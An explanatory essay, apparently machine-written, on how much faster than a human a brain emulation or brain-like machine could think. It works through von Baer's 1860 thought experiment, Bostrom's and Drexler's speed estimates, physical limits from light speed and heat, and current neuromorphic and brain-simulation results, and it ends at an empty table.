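# Would a Mind Running Thousands of Times Faster Than a Human Still Be Human-Like?

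## What it means for a mind to run faster

A sped-up mind does what a human mind does in much less time. The idea comes up mostly in writing on brain emulation and in the philosophy of mind, as a thought experiment that changes only speed. A person keeps the same memories, temperament and habits of reasoning, but each step of thought finishes a thousand or a million times faster than it would in a biological brain, while the outside world continues at its usual pace.

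Writers on the subject usually discuss one of two kinds of machine. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A brain-like machine is hardware that works like a brain, with many simple units active at once, whether or not it copies a particular person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so claims about a fast emulation rest largely on arithmetic and argument.

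The speed-up factor, k, is the number of seconds of a mind's own processing that take place in one second of ordinary time. A normal human has k = 1. Objective time is time as clocks in the ordinary world measure it, and subjective time is time counted by the mind's own processing. The relation between them is a multiplication:

subjective time = k × objective time

For an emulation, k is easy to measure. If the computer takes a thousandth of a second to simulate one second of brain activity, k is 1,000; if it takes an hour, k is 1/3,600. A brain-like machine that copies nobody has no original to compare it with. One can only compare how long the machine and a person take to do the same mental task, and the ratio may well differ between recognising a face and planning a journey. A single k for such a machine is therefore an approximation.

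| Objective time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 | at k = 10,000 | at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes | about 2.8 hours | about 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | about 16.7 hours | about 6.9 days | about 1.9 years |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years | about 27 years | about 2,700 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

Conversely, a subjective year takes about eight and three-quarter hours of objective time at k = 1,000, 53 minutes at k = 10,000, and 32 seconds at k = 1,000,000. At k = 1,000, a human colleague's ten-minute coffee break lasts about a week for the faster mind.

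Subjective time in this sense is a count of processing. Felt duration is how long an experience seems to the one who has it, and it may or may not follow subjective time. Even for ordinary people, an hour in a waiting room can feel longer than an hour of good conversation, although both last the same clock time at the same k and so contain the same subjective time.

### Von Baer's short-lived and long-lived men

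The thought experiment predates computers. In October 1860, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer opened the Russian Entomological Society with a lecture on which conception of living nature is the right one. He argued that people inevitably measure nature against themselves, in time as well as in space. He took the basic unit of time to be the interval a person needs to become conscious of a sense impression. He estimated this at about a sixth of a second on average and a tenth at the least, which gives a human six to ten moments of life per second. He suspected that the rate varied with the pulse. Since a rabbit's heart beats about twice as fast as a human's and an ox's about half as fast, he concluded that rabbits experience much more in an hour than cattle do.

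Von Baer then imagined a man whose life is a thousandth of the usual eighty years (29,200 days), so that he is frail with age at 29 days. His pulse and perception are a thousand times faster, so he loses none of his inner life. He could follow a passing musket ball with his eyes. Having seen the sun rise 29 times, he would trust it to rise again. But if he was born at new moon, he would have watched the moon fill and then shrink to nothing, and he would tell the young that the nights would stay dark from then on. He could know of winter only from his forebears' writings, and he might doubt them, much as von Baer's contemporaries doubted reports of past ice ages.

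Von Baer then shortened the man's life by another factor of a thousand, to 40 to 42 minutes. Grass and flowers would seem unchanging to this man. He could not see an animal move and could at best infer that it had moved, as people infer the motion of the stars from their positions an hour apart. If he were born at six on a summer evening, he would notice in old age that the sun was lower and the air cooler than in his youth, and he would reasonably predict the end of the world within a generation or two. Von Baer also considered hearing. The 29-day man would hear a tone of 18,000 vibrations a second, which von Baer took to be the highest that people can hear, as a very deep note of 18 vibrations a second. The 42-minute man would hear none of the sounds that people hear.

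These two men correspond to the first and last columns of the table, where 29 days at k = 1,000 and 42 minutes at k = 1,000,000 both come to eighty subjective years. Von Baer also imagined the reverse. A man living at a thousandth of human speed has a lifespan of 80,000 years, and a year feels to him like eight and three-quarter hours. He sees plants grow, and mushrooms appear as suddenly as the jet of a fountain that has just been turned on. If he is slowed by another factor of a thousand, he has only 189 perceptions in a year. Day and night blur together, and he sees the sun as a glowing arch across the sky.

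*The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time*, a recent popular account, calls the extreme cases the Minute Man and the Millennium Man, and describes a bullet hanging almost still in the air before the Minute Man. The lecture uses the bullet as an example for the 29-day man instead, but the arithmetic supports both versions. A bullet flying at 400 metres a second would seem to move at 40 centimetres a second to the 29-day man (k = 1,000), which is slower than a stroll, and at less than half a millimetre a second to the Minute Man (k = 1,000,000).

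Von Baer's lecture is an early case of speed considered by itself, because he gave his imaginary people a different measure of time but no new sense or deeper insight. It differs from the modern version in two ways. First, he shortened life in proportion to speed, so that each person gets the same number of impressions before dying, whereas a mind on a fast computer need not stop after eighty subjective years. Second, he assumed that felt duration keeps pace with the number of impressions. His own examples do not fit this assumption so neatly. A night of sound sleep seems short afterwards, a night of pain seems very long, and a second can drag for someone in tense expectation. He explained the first two by how much the person had lived through, which is plausible, but it means that felt duration can vary a great deal in one person whose brain has hardly changed speed.

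He concluded that the slow observer comes closer to the truth, because nature has unlimited time to work in and a longer measure of time reveals more of what it does. The shorter the measure, he thought, the stiffer and more lifeless the world looks. The 29-day man can see a musket ball in flight, but he doesn't live long enough to see the seasons change. Most later writing on fast minds focuses on what they gain.

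The biologist Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, called it an illusion that other creatures deal with the things around them in the same space and time as humans do. Magnus (2011), in *Time-plans of the organisms*, points out that subjective time is an essential part of Uexküll's theory of the umwelt, the world as a given organism perceives it.

### Speed superintelligence and its arithmetic

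The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern version of this idea its usual name, "speed superintelligence", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The term means a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, uses the term in this sense and reports Bostrom's estimate that electronic components are some ten million times faster than neurons. His simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. He illustrates it in a passage that the blogger Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. People have repeated these illustrations often enough that they are worth checking.

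Bostrom writes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human could read a book in a few seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute takes six hours, or 21,600 seconds, to read a 90,000-word book. The emulation would take a little over two seconds, so the claim holds.

The same emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon if it needed nothing from outside, such as a slow experiment or a supervisor's comments. At k = 10,000, four hours are 40,000 subjective hours, or about four and a half years counting nights, which is a reasonable length for a doctorate.

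Bostrom estimates that an emulation running a million times faster than a human (k = 1,000,000) would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours would become eight million hours, or 913 years of uninterrupted time. If a year of intellectual work means about 2,000 hours, as it does for an employee, the same day would hold 4,000 years of work. Bostrom's figure is slightly too high by the first count and much too low by the second, but it is the right order of magnitude.

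In the last illustration, a friend drops a teacup. Bostrom says that a mind at k = 10,000 could watch it sink towards the carpet over several subjective hours, with time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is too long for an ordinary drop. An object dropped from a height h falls for a time t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A one-metre drop takes 0.45 seconds, which at k = 10,000 is 4,500 subjective seconds, or 75 minutes. A fall lasting three subjective hours would have to be nearly six metres.

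The error is small and doesn't affect the main point, but the corrected scene gives a better sense of k = 10,000. In the first subjective minute the cup drops less than a fifth of a millimetre, too little for anyone to notice that it has left the hand. Just before it hits the carpet, it is falling at a little under half a millimetre per subjective second, about as fast as the tip of a 25-centimetre minute hand moves. If the friend takes a fifth of a second to react to seeing the cup fall, the fast mind waits 33 minutes for the first sign of alarm.

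### Faster, more numerous, better

*Superintelligence 5* distinguishes speed, number and quality, which discussions of machines that outthink people tend to conflate. Its example is a baker, who can improve by baking a cake sooner, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom similarly distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. He illustrates the last with the gap between humans and other animals.

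Speed is easy to confuse with number because both can add up to the same amount of thinking. One person at k = 10 and ten people at k = 1 both do eighty hours of thinking in an eight-hour day. But if the task is to find one fact on the internet, the person at k = 10 finds it in a tenth of the time a single person at k = 1 would take. Ten people at k = 1 searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one, depending on how much they differ in skill and luck and whether they find a clever way to divide the search. Such a task depends on serial speed, which is how fast one chain of dependent steps runs, rather than on how many chains run at once. Extra people help when the work splits into independent parts, though even then they have to spend some of their time telling one another what they have found.

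Large groups can be slower than their members. In an example from the reading-group notes, an employee who sees someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store reacts as quickly as anyone would, but Target as a company does no new thinking in that moment. Any thought the company gave to theft went into its procedures over the previous months or years.

A fast mind may not be able to do everything a group can. The notes suggest that it could, by taking each member's part in turn. They include the objection that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, and the reply that a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times. This reply seems too quick. A scholar who spends ten years on a problem still has one training and one set of blind spots, and she probably wouldn't find everything that ten differently trained people would find in one year. She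 may do better than they would on a task that mostly needs long, connected thought, but a higher k is unlikely to help her notice what she habitually overlooks.

Having more minds does not reliably produce better work either. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observed that the world may now have a thousand or ten thousand times as many composers as in Mozart's day, most of them with far better access to music, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts. He blamed organisation, arguing that a field can pay attention to only so much work however many people produce it. Others answered that earlier generations had made the easy discoveries and that nobody can discover general relativity twice. The historical record is consistent with both explanations, but it is evidence against the assumption that multiplying minds multiplies the best of what they do. The same caution applies to multiplying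 a mind's speed. Whether enough speed could make up for a lack of quality is disputed.

Speed in the strict sense changes how quickly a mind's steps follow one another, but not the number of minds or the kind of steps they can take. Whether a faster mind would still be human-like on the inside may depend on what speeds up. If every process in the mind and everything that reaches it from outside sped up by the same factor, it is hard to see what in the mind could register the change. The result could be quite different if only some processes sped up, or if the senses received input from a world that had not sped up. A separate question is how the mind would relate to everything that kept its old pace, including its own body, if it has one, and the friend who starts to look worried only half an hour, by the mind's clock, after the cup began to fall.

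## Why a brain-like machine could run faster than a brain

The case for a k in the thousands or millions is that electronic components are much faster than neurons, so a machine that connected them in the pattern of a brain should have the same thoughts sooner. This comparison is easy to get wrong because a brain and an ordinary computer use their parts in very different ways.

### The hundred-step argument

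A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a brain that recognises a face in under a second can take only a small number of steps in a row. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed this out in the early 1980s, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) give the full argument in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. A person can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If each neural step takes five milliseconds, the brain can take about a hundred steps in a row in half a second. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and handled them less generally.

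The brain needs so few steps because it does an enormous amount in each one. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, puts the brain at about 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, or 10^15 connections in total. If every connection performed one small operation at each of the hundred steps, naming one picture would take 10^17 operations. A machine that performed them one at a time, at a billion a second, would need more than three years, far longer than a brain takes, even though its parts would be much faster than neurons.

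Feldman and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Their model of it has 26 simple units, which stand for possible readings of the corners, the lines and the whole cube. At each step, every unit adds up the signals from the units connected to it. Units with compatible readings excite each other, and units with conflicting readings inhibit each other. All 26 adjust at once until the units for one orientation are fully active and the others are inactive, so the network never goes through the possibilities one by one.

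*There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg's 2018 paper on the effects of faster computing, calls the longest chain of dependent steps in a task its critical path. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million steps on one processor. With enough processors it takes about twenty, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Extra processors can't skip ahead when calculating the motion of three bodies that attract one another, because each position depends on the previous one. The hundred-step argument limits the critical path of a quick human judgement to about a hundred steps.

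Suppose engineers kept the brain's wiring but replaced each part with one that works a million times faster. The hundred steps would take half a microsecond instead of half a second, and long trains of thought would speed up by the same factor. A month of continuous thought is about half a billion neural steps in a row, which the machine would finish in 2.6 seconds at k = 1,000,000. The speed-up factor depends only on how long each step takes. The hundred-step argument implies that a machine could achieve this speed-up if it had enough hardware to do all the work of each step at once.

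The argument has drawn objections from people who think the mind works by applying rules to symbols, as a conventional program does. Two of them, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, replied that the hundred-step limit rules out only the absurd idea that a brain carries out such rules the way an electronic computer does, as quoted by the cognitive scientists Chater and Oaksford. This dispute hardly matters for the question of speed, because a machine that reproduces each of the hundred steps faster will finish sooner, whatever the steps compute.

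The content of a single step matters much more. Pressing "print" is one step for the person at the keyboard but many for the computer and the printer. If a neuron's five milliseconds contain a long sequence of chemical events that affect what the person thinks, the machine must reproduce that sequence too. A hundred neural steps may then become a hundred thousand electronic ones.

### Drexler's million and ten million

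In *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on building machines atom by atom, the engineer Eric Drexler estimated how fast AI hardware structured like a brain could run. He compared switches with synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, and electrical signals with nerve signals.

| | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | about 1 millisecond | about 12 picoseconds | about 80 million |
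| Speed of signals | under 100 metres a second | about 100 million metres a second | about 1 million |

A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. Drexler rounds the first ratio up to a hundred million. He bases his estimate on the smaller ratio because a switch cannot respond to a signal that has not arrived. That gives a k of about a million for a machine the size of a brain.

A smaller machine would have shorter wires. Drexler treats the brain as a box ten centimetres across and argues that a machine with the same structure would fit into one cubic centimetre. Every path would then be a tenth as long, and k would rise to over ten million.

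Drexler's notes contain the calculation behind the cubic centimetre. He gives each of 10^15 synapses its own tiny mechanical computer, which adjusts the switch as living chemistry adjusts a synapse. At 0.0003 cubic micrometres each, the computers fill 0.3 cubic centimetres, and he allows another 0.3 for their memory. Wires a hundred times thinner than nerve fibres add only about 0.01 cubic centimetres. The arithmetic is correct, but the design depends on technology that still doesn't exist. Each computer would have the volume of a cube 67 nanometres across, and Drexler wanted it to be equivalent to a 1980s microprocessor. On a current chip, that space would hold about one transistor.

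Learning raises another difficulty. Synapses change as a person learns, and over longer periods new ones form and old ones disappear. Drexler planned for molecular machinery to rebuild the switches and expected it to make a million motions a second. At k = 1,000,000, that is one motion per subjective second. If a brain takes an hour to form a new synapse, the machinery has 3.6 milliseconds, time for 3,600 motions, to make the corresponding change. That might be enough if it moves large prefabricated parts, but not if it has to place atoms one at a time. A mind in such a machine might think a million times faster than a person but learn at a smaller speedup.

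### How large a fast mind can be

Better switches would do little for a brain-sized machine, because no signal travels faster than light. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses ten centimetres in one millisecond, while light takes a third of a nanosecond. Light is therefore three million times faster, and that is the highest speedup, k, at which the machine's longest and fastest connections could speed up as much as everything else.

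The same reasoning gives a limit for any size. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine running at a given k must be no wider than

300 kilometres ÷ k

if a signal is to cross it in a subjective millisecond, as it does in a brain.

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross it | Highest k |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres (a large data hall) | 330 nanoseconds | 3,000 |
| 10 metres | 33 nanoseconds | 30,000 |
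| 10 centimetres (about a brain) | 0.33 nanoseconds | 3,000,000 |
| 1 centimetre | 0.033 nanoseconds | 30,000,000 |

Real signals travel slower than light. Sandberg gives 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light for electric cables and about 70 per cent for optical fibres, so a brain-sized machine using fibres could run at most about two million times faster than a brain. He also notes that molecules begin to break up if they have to change state more than about 10^15 times a second. Current switches are far from that limit, but getting closer to it would not remove the signal delay in a large machine, because light travels only 300 nanometres in 10^-15 seconds, less than the length of most bacteria.

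The limit is strict only if every delay in the brain has to shrink by the same factor. Most fibres inside the brain conduct signals at well below 100 metres a second, so electronics could speed them up by a factor of more than three million. A neural step takes several milliseconds, most of which is not travel time. A machine with very fast switches could therefore make up for slow wires and complete an average step perhaps ten million times faster than a brain. But its signals would then arrive in a different order, and nobody knows how much of a person's thinking depends on that timing.

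### Fifteen megawatts in a coffee mug

Drexler thought that if anything kept such machines below their top speed, it would be heat. He described a deliberately cautious design that runs a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times more heat. It is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels, with a water pipe as wide as the block bolted to each end. It draws fifteen megawatts, and three tons of boiling-hot water leave it every minute.

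The figures are consistent. A human brain uses 15 to 20 watts, and a million times 15 watts is 15 megawatts, or 900 million joules a minute. Heating a kilogram of water from 20 to 100 degrees takes about 335,000 joules, so the machine needs about 2,700 kilograms of water a minute, which is three American tons. Drexler says that in ten seconds the machine does as much design work as an engineer working eight hours a day for a year. Ten seconds at k = 1,000,000 are about 2,800 subjective hours, and the engineer's year has 2,920. His price of a dollar for the electricity used in those ten seconds works out at 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was low even for 1986, but not by enough to affect the comparison with an engineer's salary.

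The mug-sized machine would be very hard to build. If it is eight centimetres wide and ten tall, each cubic centimetre gives off about 30 kilowatts, roughly 300 times the power density in the core of a nuclear power reactor. Water would come down the pipe at nine metres a second. If the channels take up half of the block, the water would pass through in less than six milliseconds and have to warm by 80 degrees on the way. Only very fine channels could transfer heat that quickly, and forcing water through them at that speed takes high pressure. Drexler specifies high pressure, and nothing in the design breaks a physical law. The cubic-centimetre version would be much harder to cool, because at ten million times the speed of a brain and the same energy per operation, it would give off 150 megawatts.

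All these figures are based on the assumption that heat grows only in proportion to speed, which is true if each operation uses the same energy however fast the machine runs. But making an ordinary chip run faster usually requires a higher voltage, and the energy of each switching operation grows with the square of the voltage, so heat rises faster than speed. This is a major reason manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s.

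Drexler's defence is that the machine would be made of better materials than a brain. To carry signals a million times faster, a wire needs a million times the current, and because the heat from its resistance grows with the square of the current, that heat would rise by a factor of 10^12. But copper conducts about forty million times better than the inside of a neuron, so the increase is only 25,000-fold, well below the millionfold increase he allows for. If that allowance grows in proportion to the speedup, heat from resistance would exceed it only at speedups above 40 million. Thinner wires have more resistance, though, so the margin shrinks as the machine gets smaller.

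He also cites an estimate that a neuron uses over a billion electronvolts each time it fires. At an average of one firing per second, 10^11 neurons would use 16 watts, which is about right for a whole brain. By his calculation, a tiny electrically driven relay could switch using less than a hundred electronvolts, ten million times less. But one relay can't replace a neuron, because each firing acts on some 10^4 synapses. That leaves about 100,000 electronvolts per synapse, about a thousand times what a relay operation uses. If the little computer at each synapse has to perform more than a thousand such operations every time a signal arrives, it loses its energy advantage over biology.

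The heat problem is much milder at lower speeds. A machine that used as much energy per operation as a brain would need 1.5 kilowatts at k = 100, about as much as an electric heater, and 15 kilowatts at k = 1,000.

### Cannell's memristor cortex

In 2011 Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and the brain, proposed a design for a brain-like machine that he thought engineers could build in the near future if they had a complete map of the brain's circuits and a large research budget. The design used memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A memristor can store a value and act on a signal in the same place, much as a synapse does. An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart, so it spends much of its time moving data between them.

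Keeping memory separate from processing requires a great deal of hardware at high speed. Cannell assumed 10^14 synapses, a tenth of Drexler's number. If each is used once per subjective second at k = 1,000,000, the machine has to look up 10^20 connection strengths every second. A current AI chip reads roughly 10^13 bytes a second from its main memory, so even at one byte per synapse, the machine would need ten million chips. A machine with a memristor at every synapse would not need these lookups.

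Cannell budgeted for a couple of hundred terabytes of memristors at an expected price of about a dollar per gigabyte, or $200,000 for the parts. Since the components could switch billions of times a second, he expected the whole cortex to run about a million times faster than a biological one. He guessed that a finished machine might cost millions of dollars and use a megawatt. If heat grew in proportion to speed, a 20-watt brain would need 20 megawatts to run a million times faster, so his guess implies that each operation would use a twentieth of the energy it uses in the brain.

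Cannell saw traffic between regions as the harder problem. He estimated that the brain's long-distance fibres carry about 100 gigabits a second, or one bit per second for each neuron. Running a million times faster would require 100 petabits a second. A single optical fibre can carry some tens of terabits a second, so the machine would need several thousand of them. That is an awkward amount of cabling for one machine, but it is physically possible, and Cannell expected optical links between chips to make it practical.

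Cannell relied on a Hewlett-Packard forecast that dense, affordable memristor memory would be on sale in 2013. The company missed that date, and its 2017 prototype of The Machine, its planned memristor computer, used conventional memory. Related components have since reached the market, mostly as small memories inside other chips. The missed forecast counts against Cannell's price and timetable, but we can infer little from it about the speed such a device could reach.

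Another objection is that synapses grow, and where they grow affects what the brain can do, whereas a memristor may resemble only a synapse that already connects two neurons. Cannell's design has one component where Drexler's has a computer and a set of construction tools, so it is cheaper but leaves out more of the biology.

In 1987, Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but thought the number of connections was a much more serious obstacle. A neuron can send its output to thousands of others, while a component on a conventional chip of the time rarely fed as many as six. Engineers can get round this by sharing wires. If a nerve fibre carries at most a thousand pulses a second and a wire can carry a billion, one wire can do the work of a million fibres by taking their signals in turn. One fast multiplier can serve a million synapses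 in the same way.

But sharing a wire uses up its speed advantage. A wire that carries the signals of a million fibres has no capacity left to run them faster than a living brain does. At k = 1,000 it can serve only a thousand fibres, and at k = 1,000,000 every fibre needs its own wire. The amount of hardware therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to k. More hardware takes up more room, which lowers the highest k that the speed of light allows. A machine that needs a hundred-metre hall cannot keep its distant parts synchronized above k = 3,000, however fast its chips are.

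### The 10,000-fold figure

A more modest estimate, 10,000 times faster, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains the calculation. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, and fast neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. If it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, or spike, the ratio falls to 10,000.

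Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a much simpler machine, in which transistors record which neurons are firing and fixed circuits work out which will fire next. It would run at the speed of its transistors, but they concede that it would probably not think like a brain, since spikes vary in shape and strength, and that it could not learn, since its rules are fixed. They therefore suppose that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and must change a thousand times in sequence for every spike. They consider this a generous allowance for the brain's complexity.

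The thousand operations in the estimate are the ones that must happen in sequence. The usual objection is that a spike takes far more, because it reaches a thousand synapses or more, each of which does something like a multiplication, and a circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors. That adds up to millions of transistor operations per spike, but most of them can happen at the same time. For a neuron with 10,000 inputs, a machine with enough circuits can do all the multiplications at once, in about eight ticks of the processor's clock. It can then add the results in pairs, which takes fourteen rounds of four ticks each. The total is about 64 ticks, far fewer than a thousand.

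Answering the objection therefore requires a much bigger machine, but not necessarily a slower one. The objection applies fully to a computer that lacks the extra circuits and has to process the synapses one at a time. This is one reason the clock speed of a present-day chip is a poor guide to how fast an AI system thinks.

The number 100 is easier to dispute. A neuron that fires 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds between spikes, but Feldman and colleagues put the brain's basic step at a few milliseconds. A chip that runs a billion operations a second completes a thousand in one microsecond, which is 10,000 times shorter than 10 milliseconds, 5,000 times shorter than 5 milliseconds and 1,000 times shorter than 1 millisecond. Chips that run several billion operations a second offset part of this reduction. A speedup of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands seems a fairer estimate than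 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares also count only the work of passing a spike along, and leave out the processes that determine whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors those processes would take, but they would be surprised if they needed well over a thousand sequential operations, because biology tends to do things in parallel. That is a reasonable guess, and the hundred-step argument gives it some indirect support. But that argument is about networks of neurons, and it doesn't show that the chemistry inside each neuron also takes few sequential steps.

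A k of 10,000 is also much easier to house and cool. The machine could be up to 30 metres across, and it would use 150 to 200 kilowatts if each operation took as much energy as it does in the brain. Current AI chips use about a picojoule for a multiplication and an addition, roughly sixty times the energy that Drexler's figures imply the brain uses to send a signal across a synapse. The same machine built with present-day electronics might therefore need about ten megawatts, and more if it had to fetch the connection strengths from a separate memory.

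### What depends on the brain

The speed of light, the switching time of a transistor and the heat that a litre of water can carry away are all well measured. Given these values, a machine with as many parts as a brain could pass signals roughly a million times faster, provided that engineers can make the parts small and efficient enough. Claims that they can are forecasts, and the forecast of Drexler's molecular computers is far more speculative than that of faster optical links.

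Every estimate of the speedup k depends on how much of a neuron the machine has to copy, which is a question about biology. If copying a five-millisecond neural step takes a single switching operation, signal delays set the limit and k can reach the millions. If it takes a thousand operations in a row, on a chip that performs a billion a second, k is about 5,000. If it takes a million in a row on the same chip, k is about 5, and the sped-up person would notice that colleagues were slow but would hardly see a teacup hang in the air.

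Slower processes in the brain add to the uncertainty. Chemicals that spread between cells affect mood and attention over seconds or minutes, and some lasting memories depend on cells making new proteins over hours. A machine couldn't make real molecules spread a million times faster through the same fluid, so it would have to calculate their effects, as Drexler proposed doing by having the computers at neighbouring synapses exchange messages. If a rough calculation is good enough, these processes add little computing, since a machine has a million times longer to work out a change that takes an hour than one that takes a few milliseconds. If the details matter, simulating them could take more computing than simulating all the spikes. A machine that left these processes out to save hardware might still be very fast, but it would differ from the brain in more than speed.

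## How fast brain simulations and AI systems run today

Engineers have built circuits that run a thousand times faster than the neurons they imitate, but a whole silicon wafer of these circuits holds only about 200,000 artificial neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest and most detailed brain simulations run on supercomputers, and all of those with a known speed run slower than a living brain. Language models don't copy a brain, so they have no single speed-up factor k.

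### A thousand times faster, with 512 neurons on a chip

A neuromorphic chip imitates neurons with physical circuits, whereas an ordinary simulation calculates each neuron's voltage in small time steps. On BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic chip from Heidelberg University, each neuron is an analogue circuit whose voltage rises and falls as a real neuron's does, so no processor has to calculate it. Only the spikes travel as digital messages.

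Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues reported the first experiments on the chip in *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) and said it runs at 1,000 times biological speed. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives the same speedup for a single chip with 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. That is 256 synapses per neuron, whereas a human neuron has more than a thousand on average. If the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, matching that number would take about 760 million chips.

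*Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), a review of brain-inspired hardware, explains that the BrainScaleS circuits are fast because they combine large currents with small capacitors, which charge and discharge quickly. A neuron's membrane also stores charge and leaks it, typically over about 20 milliseconds. At a speedup of k = 1,000, the circuits reduce this to 20 microseconds. The same design prevents them from running slowly enough to interact with the ordinary world in real time.

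An earlier system, BrainScaleS-1, put up to 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses on one silicon wafer and ran at 1,000 to 10,000 times biological speed, according to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020). The same paper describes two digital chips that run in real time, IBM's TrueNorth with a million neurons and Intel's first Loihi with 130,000. Real-time speed (k = 1) suits chips that have to work with cameras or motors, while a k of 1,000 helps researchers study slow processes such as learning, because a day of brain time takes about 86 seconds.

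An accelerated network that acts on its surroundings needs them to respond at its own pace. If a robot arm takes a tenth of a second to move, a network at k = 1,000 waits 100 subjective seconds for the result. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments that avoided this delay by simulating the surroundings on the chip. In one, a small digital processor beside the analogue neurons ran a simplified game of Pong. It sent the ball's horizontal position to a two-layer network, read the network's output as a target for the paddle, and rewarded accurate aim. It also adjusted each synapse according to the reward and the recent activity of the neurons on either side. The network learned to keep the paddle roughly centred under the ball.

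In the other experiment, the processor simulated an insect and its senses while the analogue neurons ran a navigation circuit based on the bee's brain. The insect first wandered at random. The circuit tracked the insect's heading and how the scene moved past its eyes, then steered it back to its starting point. It did this reliably across many different outward journeys.

The team also built a real robot, the PlayPen, in which two motors slide a light sensor across a screen. They made the moving parts as light and simple as they could, because ordinary robots are far too slow for the chip. The display could still be too slow, since on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, the picture would change only once every 17 seconds of the network's time.

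Pong and the virtual insect show that a neural network can perceive, act and learn at k = 1,000 when its surroundings are also fast. Both worlds were simple enough for a small processor to simulate. A world detailed enough for a person would also have to run a thousand times faster than real time, and simulating it would take far more computing power.

### Flies, mice and 86 billion simple neurons

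*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing, at a chosen level of detail, the brain processes that cause them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was gone.

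The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which researchers have a complete wiring diagram of the adult brain. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated all of its roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. They modelled each neuron as a single point with two variables, its voltage and its incoming signal, and kept synapse strengths fixed. They stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, which activated about 0.3 per cent of the brain's neurons. Simulating one second of brain time took 54 milliseconds with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds (k of about 19) and 12 milliseconds with steps of one millisecond (k of about 81). A standard simulator on conventional hardware needed 4.4 seconds for the same task (k of 0.23).

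The speed advantage shrank as the simulated neurons fired more often. Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire at random at a chosen rate, and weakened the synapses to keep activity from running out of control. At five spikes per second per neuron, the chips were only slightly faster than real time. At 40, simulating one second of brain activity took 4.8 to 5.8 seconds. Loihi 2 has to deliver a message each time a neuron fires, so it slows down as activity increases. A fly emulated this way might run dozens of times faster than a living fly when little of its brain was active and slower than one when much of it was, so its k would change from moment to moment.

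In November 2025, a team led by Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, working with the Allen Institute in Seattle, simulated a whole mouse cortex in much more detail on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. According to GeekWire (2025), the model has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments to capture what happens along its branches. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds.

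Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He also warned that the model is incomplete and may be inaccurate. It cannot rewire its connections, lacks the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, and has only crude sensory input.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The neurons are simple points. The number of neurons in each small region and the strength of the connections between regions come from brain scans, but the program draws the individual connections at random. To save memory, it can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random seed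 each time the neuron fires instead of storing them. This works only because the synapses never change, so the model cannot learn by changing them. The paper reports about 2,900 seconds of computation in one set of tests but not how much brain time this covered, so we cannot work out k.

| System | Neurons | Detail | Computing time per second of brain time | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
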